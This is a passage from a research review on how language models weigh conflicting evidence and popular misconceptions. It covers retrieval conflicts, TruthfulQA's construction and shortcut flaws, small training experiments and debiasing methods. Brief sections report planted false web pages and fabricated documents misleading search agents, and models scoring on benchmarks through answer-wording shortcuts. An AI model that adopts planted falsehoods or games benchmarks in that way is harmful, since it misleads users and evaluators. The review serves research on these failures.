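Real disputes add another difficulty because the sources differ in quality. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 claims for which Google returned pages on both sides, and gave models the five most relevant paragraphs for each. They then examined 50 errors by Llama 3.1 8B and found that it frequently followed three unreliable sources over a single authoritative one that contradicted them, even though the prompt included background on the sources' reliability. Ge and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 errors were of this kind, so the analysis doesn't show how common the problem is.

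Another test used explicit counting, in which the model answered the question from each paragraph separately and the most common answer won. Llama's accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 71.4% when it read the paragraphs together. However, 486 of the 611 claims are false, so a program that always answered "no" would score 79.5%.

Macro-F1 reveals the problem because it averages separate scores for true and false claims. The majority vote scored 46.0 and ordinary prompting scored 66.1, while a program that always answered "no" would score about 44. The majority vote must therefore have rejected nearly every true claim, possibly because the model answered "no" whenever a single paragraph contained too little evidence. If so, the vote reflects missing evidence as much as popular falsehoods.

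Models may give more weight to a source's date than to its reliability. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable.

### The model's own belief

A model's prior belief also affects how it weighs the passages. This belief can help the model keep a true answer when most passages support a false one, but it can also make the model more likely to accept the false answer.

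In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and sports records. Each question came with one document, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. When GPT-4o had known the right answer but the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time and kept its own answer 33% of the time. Claude Opus followed the wrong document only 31% of the time. When their own answer had been wrong and the document was correct, both models accepted the document about 90% of the time. These models are now old, but the experiment shows why resistance to documents is useful only if a model can also accept a correction.

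Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of a model's own answer lowered its chance of doing so by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models also rejected extreme errors more often than slight ones. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the wrong document less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

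A simple calculation shows how belief and numbers could combine. Suppose that a model initially favours the true answer by 4 to 1 and that each passage doubles the odds of the answer it supports. With one passage for the true answer and three against it, the odds become

4 × 2 / 2³ = 1

so the two answers tie. If the model recognises that the three are copies and counts them once, the odds stay at 4 to 1. But suppose that the model has learned the misconception and initially favours the false answer by 4 to 1. The odds for the true answer are then

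(1/4) × 2 / 2³ = 1/16

which is a probability of about 6%. Counting the copies once raises this only to 20%. Recognising copies prevents the majority from adding unjustified weight, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the model had already learned.

Messy online text can weaken a correct belief even when it contains no clear majority. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, gave eight models Reddit posts to help them check 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates. Four of the models are shown here:

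| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Retrieval lowered the accuracy of all eight models. The search results included a misleading post for 21% of the claims when one post was returned and for 45% when five were. Yet four of the models did better with five posts than with one, so greater exposure to misleading text did not always cause more errors, perhaps because some of the extra posts helped.

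The last column is harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues labelled a post misleading whenever GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, even if GPT-4 was also wrong without it. The misleading set therefore probably includes many claims that models get wrong anyway, so comparing the first and last columns overstates the harm done by misleading posts. However, all eight models scored below 50% on these posts, so the low scores are not specific to GPT-4.

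### When the minority is right

A direct test would give a current model several passages that repeat a false answer and one that gives the true answer, then vary the number of each. The closest recent experiments use other models' opinions instead of passages. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model saw answers from seven other models. Some were correct, and the rest gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the model accepted the wrong answer.

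| Others giving the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Medium models (7 to 14 billion) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Large models (27 billion or more) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The small and medium models changed little until the right answer approached a majority, as they would if they were counting answers. The large models improved with the first dissenter and rarely followed the wrong answer, even when all seven gave it. The large models' results are encouraging, but an opinion is easier to dismiss than a passage that seems to contain evidence.

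Following the majority would still lead to many wrong answers in such systems. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that the minority held the correct answer in 25.5% of the debates in which agents disagreed.

A single false web page can be enough to mislead a model. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false page at the top of the search results, and the accuracy of frontier models dropped sharply even though correct pages were available. If these models had read all the pages and counted how many supported each answer, one false page should have had little effect. They may instead have relied on the first page and stopped searching.

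*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) also gives little support to the idea that models simply count passages. It tested agents that search the web and write reports, using fabricated documents that looked credible. The agents sometimes adopted the false conclusions, but adding more misleading documents did not consistently make this more likely. A document's rank in the search results also had little influence. *The Synthetic Web* put its false page only in first place and so couldn't compare ranks, which means the two results don't directly conflict.

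A model may not mention the minority passage even when that passage is in its prompt. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models searched texts of about 1,000 words that contained two conflicting answers, and almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but when the researchers removed that instruction from some of the tests, the models still didn't report most of the conflicts. Naphade's models, however, detected about 90% of conflicts in a test designed to measure detection. A user who asks only for the answer may therefore never learn that the passages conflict.

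## Common misconceptions: benchmarks and training experiments

Most of the tests described so far cover ordinary facts rather than misconceptions, where a frequency prior should do the most damage. The best-known test of misconceptions is TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2021).

### How TruthfulQA works

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote them in two steps:

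1. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They dropped the questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437.
2. They then used this experience to write 380 more, without trying them on the model.

When asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces.

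An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. Because a model could get a perfect score by never answering, Lin and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was informative.

Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do worse. A larger model usually fits its training text better, which should reduce errors that come from not having learned enough, such as GPT-3 giving 1241 × 123 as 14812, about a tenth of the right answer. But if the training text often repeats a myth, a better fit makes the myth more likely. They called this pattern of larger models performing worse "inverse scaling".

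The original results seemed to confirm the prediction. The last column of the table shows the share of informative answers that were also true.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
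| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

The largest model was the least truthful, but mainly because it made more claims. GPT-3 models of every size were right about a fifth of the time when they gave an informative answer. Larger models could still be repeating myths more often, since more of the smaller models' false answers may have been nonsense. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model scored 12% below the smallest.

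Filtering out questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly also lowered its score. On the 380 questions that Lin and colleagues did not filter, its answers averaged 0.28 out of 1 for truth, slightly above the 0.26 of the 6.7-billion-parameter version. The smallest version still did best, with 0.38.

At best, GPT-3 answered 58% of questions truthfully, with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question reached 94%. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. A prompt that encouraged false answers lowered GPT-3's truthfulness to 12.5%. The training text was the same under both prompts, so its frequencies alone can't explain the drop.

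Lin and colleagues had indirect evidence that the false answers were imitative. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. These tests make it unlikely that odd phrasing caused most of the errors. They don't show that an error became more likely as its myth became more common, because Lin and colleagues did not count how often the myths occur in GPT-3's training text.

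### Why larger models stopped doing worse

The trend began to reverse soon after the benchmark came out. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models, and three families improved with scale at large sizes on the multiple-choice version. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences to follow instructions, DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily for quality, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, Anthropic's model showed the same inverse scaling as GPT-3, which is good evidence that later training can reverse the trend.

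By 2025, the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often scored highest on TruthfulQA, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely TruthfulQA scores follow general ability. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The correlation was 0.81 for 26 chat models and 0.70 for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text. Among the chat models, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and the computing power used in training was 0.83.

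The result for base models counts more against the original prediction, because these models have had no instruction training to correct them. But the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The benchmark may still measure something about misconceptions despite the high correlation, because more medical knowledge gives a model more basis for rejecting a medical myth.

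Flaws in the answer options make the newer scores harder to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A model could, for instance, pick the option that differs from the others or rule out options that reword one another. These shortcuts matter when a model sees all the options together. In Lin and colleagues' own scoring, the model rated each option separately and so couldn't compare them.

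Evans and colleagues responded with a version of TruthfulQA that offers only the best true answer and the best false one. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models scored higher on this version, which they took as a sign that the extra options had not given models a clear advantage. This is weak evidence, because guessing also scores higher when there are only two options.

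The two-option version has its own flaw, which is that an answer's wording hints at whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words. True answers to questions about myths often contain "no" or "nothing", so a model can gain points through a habit of denying things.

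Namjoo and colleagues also cite a test in which a 4-billion-parameter model, trained to choose from the options alone, scored 83%. That model may have used real knowledge, since it can recognise "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" as false without reading a question. The six-feature classifier can't do this, and Namjoo and colleagues used it to find and remove the question pairs that most reinforced the pattern. In the remaining 476 pairs, the wording gave little indication of the correct answer.

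TruthfulQA has no single current score to compare with GPT-3's 58%. Namjoo and colleagues say recent models are approaching the human baseline on the two-option version. On one public leaderboard, the top TruthfulQA score in May 2026 was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. Such a small model is unlikely to be the best available, so the leaderboard probably omits most of the strongest systems.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text, may also have raised the scores. Lin and colleagues put the questions and reference answers online in 2021, and a model trained on them could learn to reject only these myths. The size of this effect is unknown. Contamination is also hard to detect automatically. In *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, GPT-5 detected it with 71% accuracy when using Google results.

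### Fifty myths about psychology

A test outside TruthfulQA also suggests that newer models often reject popular myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements from a book on psychological myths, such as "We only use 10% of our brains", and asked whether each was true. In an earlier study by other researchers, junior psychology students believed 63% of these statements and senior students believed 51%.

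The table shows the share of the myths each model accepted. In the second column, the prompt also included one passage that a word-matching search found on the web. In the last two columns, it included a passage that a language model wrote to refute or support the myth.

| Model | Statement alone | With web passage | With refuting passage | With supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 20% | 0% | 65% |
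| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 16% | 8% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 10% | 0% | 51% |

The models did much better than the students, but the test has no true statements, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. Some of the statements are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels "stigmatize and cause harm to people."

A single supporting passage made three of the four models accept far more myths. The models generally accepted the most myths when the user's prompt began "I truly believe" and the fewest when it began "I'm very sceptical of".

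Koopman and Zuccon suggest the training text may have contained more refutations of these myths than support for them. They couldn't check because most developers keep their training data secret.

### What a misconception score can't show

A model can give a popular false answer for reasons other than how often the myth appears in its training text. It may not have learned the fact, may have followed a hint in the prompt, or may have combined true statements into a false one, as in knowledge overshadowing. Even when a model repeats a myth from its training text, the error might depend on how confidently or consistently writers assert the myth rather than on how many do.

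To find out, researchers would have to count how many documents assert each myth and how many deny it, then check whether errors correlate with those counts. Neither TruthfulQA nor the psychology study does this. PopMCQ measures the popularity of names, not claims. The closest test is still Jia, Sontag and Agrawal's study of 12 medical claims, which estimated how many documents were on each side. No larger misconception benchmark appears to include such counts.

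The alternative is to train models from scratch on text in which the experimenter sets the frequencies.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov did this in the experiment described earlier, which paired each of 5,000 math problems with a correct solution and a wrong one. In a typical random error, 6x + 15 − 4x became 2x + 11, while a consistent false rule always expanded a(b + c) to ab + c.

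The usual way to score such a model is to check whether it rates the correct solution above one particular wrong one. This overstates its preference for the truth. Suppose that a model gives the correct solution 50% of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong ones. The correct solution then beats each of them by 50% to 5%, although the model has no overall preference for being right. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have produced:

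share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

The earlier results for the 86-million-parameter model, the largest in the main experiment, used this measure. The model scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a consistent false rule, where frequency matching gives 50%. When scored against only the random error it had seen, the model appeared to give the correct solution 77.6% of the time.

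The smaller models scored below 50% even against random errors, and the smallest, with 3.5 million parameters, scored 18.6%. The smallest models had not learned the mathematics well enough for the measure to reveal a preference, so these low scores don't mean they preferred falsehoods. In a related experiment without any false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters still put about a third of its probability on wrong answers it had never seen.

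The kind of error also affected what the models wrote. With greedy decoding on 500 test problems, 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with a false rule.

Krestnikov found no preference for the truth on ordinary text either, when the errors were consistent. He changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed list, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text rated the original version of a new paragraph higher only 46% to 49% of the time. This is the part of the study closest to factual knowledge.

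Real myths often conflict with other things people write, and a related test suggests that such conflicts can help models favor the truth. When Krestnikov added cross-checks that tied the false rule to other kinds of problem, models preferred the correct solution in 61% to 71% of pairs, up from about half. He used only the simpler pairwise score here, and the advantage was smaller in larger models, so it's unclear how well the result would apply to myths in a large corpus.

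### When most of the solutions are wrong

Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models with two or four random errors for each correct solution. The last column of the table covers only the problems whose solutions were all the same length, because shorter solutions tend to get higher probabilities.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Frequency matching | Correct share | Correct share, equal lengths |
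|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The result in the first row is slightly below the main experiment's 59.0% because this test used a broader set of problems. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

When random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the correct solution's share of the probability fell, but by less than the ratio would imply. With four errors for each correct solution, the correct one kept 36% of the probability instead of 20%. If the errors split the remaining 64% evenly, each would get 16%, and greedy decoding would still tend to favour the correct solution. The painter's birth year is a case like this, because the wrong answers differ from one another.

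A consistent false majority had a very different effect when Krestnikov tested it on his smallest models, using a corpus that paired each problem with either a correct or a false solution.

| Share of solutions following the false rule | Test problems where the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

The right-hand column counts the problems on which the false solution got the higher average probability per token. The false solution can score higher on 72% of problems even if the model gives it only slightly more probability on each. But if users receive only the higher-scoring solution, a falsehood that makes up 60% of the corpus makes up 72% of the answers. The falsehood is then amplified relative to the corpus, even though no one added a frequency prior.

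Krestnikov's models are very small and trained on formal problems, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. In an earlier version of the paper, he argued that models favour the truth because a correct system of rules is easier to compress than a collection of errors. He has since withdrawn this explanation, which his control experiments did not support. When he made a false rule more complicated, the correct solution's share did not rise.

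Whether the model could predict which error would appear seemed to matter more. In one test, the last digit of one number in the problem selected one of ten numbers in a table, and that number determined the error. The correct share fell to 43–45% in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, compared with 55–57% when the models could not predict the errors. The models still rated the correct solution above the error that the rule produced, so the fall may reflect lower confidence in the right answer rather than a preference for the wrong one.

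### How a model could learn to recognise falsehood

A model can learn to distinguish true statements from false ones, even though training doesn't reliably favour the truth. Researchers can often detect the difference in a model's internal vectors with a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a flat boundary. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn this distinction because true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model can predict the next sentence on the page better by giving accurate statements a lower probability.

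They tested this idea in an artificial world where each training example has two statements, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. With probability ρ, both statements are true. Otherwise, the program replaces both answers with random ones. A model that works out from the first statement which case it is in can predict the second better. In the limit of very many possible answers, the average gain is

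H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. This is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even at 99%, the models learned the distinction, in two stages. They memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training examples, but their internal vectors separated true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. Ravfogel and colleagues traced this separation to a comparison between the answer the model recalls for a subject and the answer in the text. The vectors for the two answers partly cancel when the answers match, while a mismatch leaves a larger remainder and the model becomes less confident about the next answer.

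Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, responded similarly to false statements. It gave a correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its internal vectors in the direction associated with true statements tended to raise that probability again.

In the artificial world, "true" means the answer that the training text gives most often for a subject. The errors were random and usually rare, so the most frequent answer was always the correct one. If a myth outnumbered its correction, the same mechanism might label the myth as true and the correction as false. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from how the model compares the text with what it has memorised.

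The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used a set of news articles in which annotators had labelled 2.1% of the events as certainly false, and found two such events in one article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an event labelled false is often one that the article correctly says did not take place. The result shows that denials cluster, which doesn't establish that falsehoods do.

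### Checkpoints that switch between true and plausible

A model's ability to tell truth from what merely sounds true can also appear and disappear during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They gave the model examples that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then asked it about either a surprising truth or a common misconception. The 287 surprising truths include the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and the 277 misconceptions include the claim that frogs are reptiles.

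Accuracy rose and fell during training. Some checkpoints judged the claims well, later ones went back to accepting what sounded true, and still later ones recovered. Wen and colleagues found similar switches in other tasks. In one arithmetic test, the answers to the examples run 1, 2, 3, but the answer to the next problem breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ten standard benchmarks remained stable throughout training.

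OLMo's developers shuffled the training text, so the proportion of myths to corrections probably changed very little between neighbouring checkpoints. A myth's cumulative frequency therefore can't explain a sudden switch by itself. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple and more general ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses. In support of this, they could steer the arithmetic result by choosing the text for further training.

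They did not measure how often the claims occur in the corpus, and claims that sound true are not always the ones people write most often. The fact about Mercury sounds false, but it often appears in trivia lists, so assertions of it may well outnumber denials. The switches could also have another cause. The right answer is always "true" for the surprising truths and "false" for the misconceptions, so a checkpoint that drifted toward answering "false" would do worse on the first set and better on the second, without judging any claim differently.

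### Voting over repeated samples

Asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer can remove occasional mistakes. This method, known as self-consistency, is a form of frequency weighting that uses the model's own output as the corpus. However, as in Condorcet's theorem, voting between two answers favors whichever is already more likely. If a model has learned a misconception and gives the false answer 70% of the time, a majority vote among five samples is false 84% of the time. Surprisingly popular voting, which selects answers that get more votes than the voters expected, is designed to avoid this problem.

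In their 2026 audit, Meyer and colleagues found that four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors on TriviaQA questions and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight were unanimous, so voting could not have corrected them. These errors included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance.

Nine errors are too few for a reliable rate. Four out of nine is 44%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 79%. The number of errors also depends on how the answers were marked. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. They didn't give the answers marked right the same check, so they may have missed some errors. They also excluded one disputed question, about the origin of French fries, which left 99 questions.

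Agreement between samples was also a weaker sign of correctness than the confidence the models stated with their first answers. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had higher stated confidence 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet, counting ties as half. The right one had higher agreement with the three extra samples only 77% and 79% of the time, respectively.

Meyer and colleagues call the repeated errors shared misconceptions, but they did not look up the wrong answers in any corpus, and TriviaQA doesn't target popular myths. Some of the errors may be common among people, and others may be specific to one model.

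## Ways to discount frequency

Taking a majority vote among a model's answers doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Researchers have tried to discount an answer's popularity, for example by changing the model's probabilities, lowering its confidence or giving copied pages less weight. Any such method can overcorrect and reject a true answer because it is popular. Published results often don't show this problem, because many of the tests include only questions whose popular answer is wrong.

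### Dividing out an answer's popularity

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how likely an answer is after the question with how likely it is in general:

PMI = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt) ]

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues proposed scoring each multiple-choice answer by dividing its probability given the question by its probability given a short, neutral prompt from the same subject area. The answer with the highest ratio is chosen, so a name the model tends to produce anyway needs more support from the question.

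Suppose a model has to choose between two astronauts, and that a neutral prompt such as "The American astronaut was" brings up John Glenn more often than Alan Shepard:

| Question | Answer | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American in space | Glenn | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| First American in space | Shepard | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 |
| First American to orbit the Earth | Glenn | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
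| First American to orbit the Earth | Shepard | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 |

PMI picks Shepard both times, which corrects the model's first answer but replaces its second, which was right. A weaker correction avoids this by raising the denominator to a power β between 0 and 1. In this example, any β from 0.25 to 0.75 gets both questions right, including the 2/3 that Magnini and colleagues used for web counts in 2002. Other questions would need other values, so a developer has to choose β using both examples where the popular answer is right and examples where it is wrong.

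PMI needs only the model's own probabilities, but it discounts how common a word or name is in general, so it can't correct a misconception that people attach to a particular question. Suppose that after "Cracking your knuckles causes", a model gives "no" a probability of 0.5 and "arthritis" 0.3. After a neutral prompt, it gives them 0.05 and 0.001, because "no" is a much more common word. The ratios are 10 and 300, so PMI favors the myth over "no", the start of a true answer.

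### PopDebias

The PopMCQ benchmark of Abdallah and colleagues came with a remedy, PopDebias, which measures popularity by Wikipedia page views:

1. The program takes the model's probability p for each option and a popularity score, Pop, from 0 to 1.
2. It estimates a bias strength b from clues such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its choice. It learns to do this from about 10% of the questions, for which it has the right answers.
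3. It multiplies each p by a weight w = 1 − b × Pop / (largest Pop) and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It moves all the probabilities closer together. This lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change which option is on top.

In the paper's worked example, b is 0.73 and C is the right answer:

| Option | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
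| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

PopDebias changes the choice from A to C. The numbers would be the same if A were right, and the change would then replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Abdallah and colleagues report that PopDebias's largest accuracy gain was 54.1 percentage points, which took DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 31.1% to 85.2% on the Popular Trap version of MuSiQue. But the right answer in that version is always the least popular option, so a program that ignored the question and picked the least popular option would score 100%. The gain also requires little knowledge. Falcon-7B scored 26.1% on the same questions, about what guessing would give, and PopDebias raised this to 77.0%.

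The averages over 22 models and four question sets follow the design of each version:

| Version | Right answer's popularity, by design | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not fixed | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Popular Trap | Lowest | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Gradient | Lowest | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct Contest | Not fixed | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| Reverse Control | Highest | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| None of the Above | Lowest (counted as zero) | 14.5% | 25.9% |

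Even the Baseline gain is hard to generalise from, because Abdallah and colleagues kept only questions for which at least three of GPT-4o's wrong answers were more popular than the right one. The right answer is therefore never the most popular candidate in their benchmark.

Reverse Control should be the fair test, since its right answers are supposed to be the most popular options. Abdallah and colleagues take the gain of 2.5 points as evidence that PopDebias does no harm in such cases. However, when the right option is the most popular, PopDebias gives it the smallest weight, so the method can turn right answers into wrong ones but can't raise accuracy. The gain must come from questions where the right answer was not the most popular option because Abdallah and colleagues had substituted the Baseline version. On MuSiQue, the models' choices were slightly more popular on average than the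 right answers, which also suggests that some right answers were not the most popular options. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many true, popular answers PopDebias would lose.

PopDebias also needs a fixed list of options, a page-view score for each and the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. Warning the model that popular options may be wrong is simpler, but it had little effect. On Popular Trap, the warning raised Llama-3-8B from 45.5% to 48.3% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 42.0% to 37.8%.

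### Subtracting the answer to a vaguer question

Knowledge overshadowing calls for a different correction, because there the model neglects a detail of the question. Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with and without that detail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a version called self-contrastive decoding, in which a model serves as its own comparison. The program removes the prompt's tokens one at a time to find a detail that the model seems to be ignoring. In outline, it then scores each plausible next token y as

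score(y) = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt without the detail)

This is the PMI formula again, with a comparison prompt that keeps everything except one detail.

In the earlier experiment, five of the six invented events happened in Dubai and one in Istanbul. Without a description of the event, a model that has learned these proportions gives Dubai a probability of 0.83 and Istanbul 0.17. If the description of the Istanbul event changes these only to 0.60 and 0.40, greedy decoding still answers Dubai. Contrastive decoding answers Istanbul, because the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.40/0.17 = 2.4 for Istanbul and 0.60/0.83 = 0.72 for Dubai.

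The 11.2% to 39.4% cuts in hallucination that Zhang and colleagues report are relative. The smallest is a fall from 86.1% to 76.4% for Llama-2-13B on a test set called Celebrity, and the largest is a fall from 23.1% to 14.0% for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on the dates of invented events. The other two models still had hallucination rates of 65% and 69% on Celebrity. Even so, the method did better on Celebrity than repeating the neglected condition in the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning, which changed the rates by about five percentage points at most.

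Detecting the neglected detail is also difficult. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its warnings that are right, was between 64% and 74% on Celebrity. A program that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 89% if about 81% of the prompts lead to hallucinations, as the rate for Mistral-7B suggests.

The same team's later paper on the overshadowing law includes a revised method, CoDA. It considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, which prevents a very unlikely token from being chosen just because its ratio is high. It also raises the scores of tokens that become plausible only when the detail is present. Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two small, older models. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with greedy decoding and with CoDA.

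| Test | Llama-2-7B, greedy | Llama-2-7B, CoDA | Mistral-7B, greedy | Mistral-7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Overshadow, event times | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadow, synthetic | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The headline gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 points are large, but each is the best single result on its benchmark. On MemoTrap's other three tasks, the gains were between 5.5 and 9.2 points.

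All of these tests reward the less familiar answer. In MemoTrap, the correct response completes a well-known proverb with an unusual last word, such as "thoughts" after "Actions speak louder than". In NQ-Swap, a passage contains a substitute answer, and the correct response repeats it, even if the model has memorised the real one. In ordinary use, the same behaviour could make a model accept false information from a web page.

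The Dubai example shows how the method could reject a popular answer that is correct. Suppose the model nearly ignores the description of one of the Dubai events and gives Dubai 0.82 and Istanbul 0.18. The ratios are 0.98 and 1.08, so contrastive decoding picks Istanbul, although Dubai is correct and the model was fairly confident in it. A detector that looks for neglected details would not prevent this error, because the model is neglecting one.

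Contrastive decoding needs no corpus, but it does need the model's token probabilities and many extra runs. It is also a poor fit for most misconceptions. For example, a question about cracking knuckles no longer leads the model to mention arthritis once the word "knuckles" is removed, so subtracting the vaguer question's answer probabilities would strengthen the myth.

### Lowering confidence in place of changing the answer

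A developer can also lower the system's confidence in an answer without changing the answer itself. The system might then warn the user, decline to answer or search for evidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate whether an answer was right from the model's confidence, the subject's popularity, the answer's popularity and how often the two occur together. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

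Isotonic regression, a standard method of recalibration, achieved about 90% of this drop without using popularity, lowering confidence in wrong answers to 0.305. It learns from examples how often answers at each level of confidence are right. The table compares the methods on films, songs and birthplaces combined. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the last column is the share of answers that each method correctly sorts into right and wrong using a confidence cut-off.

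| Method | Confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Network with co-occurrence | 0.265 | 0.051 | 82.6% |
| Network with all three measures | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |

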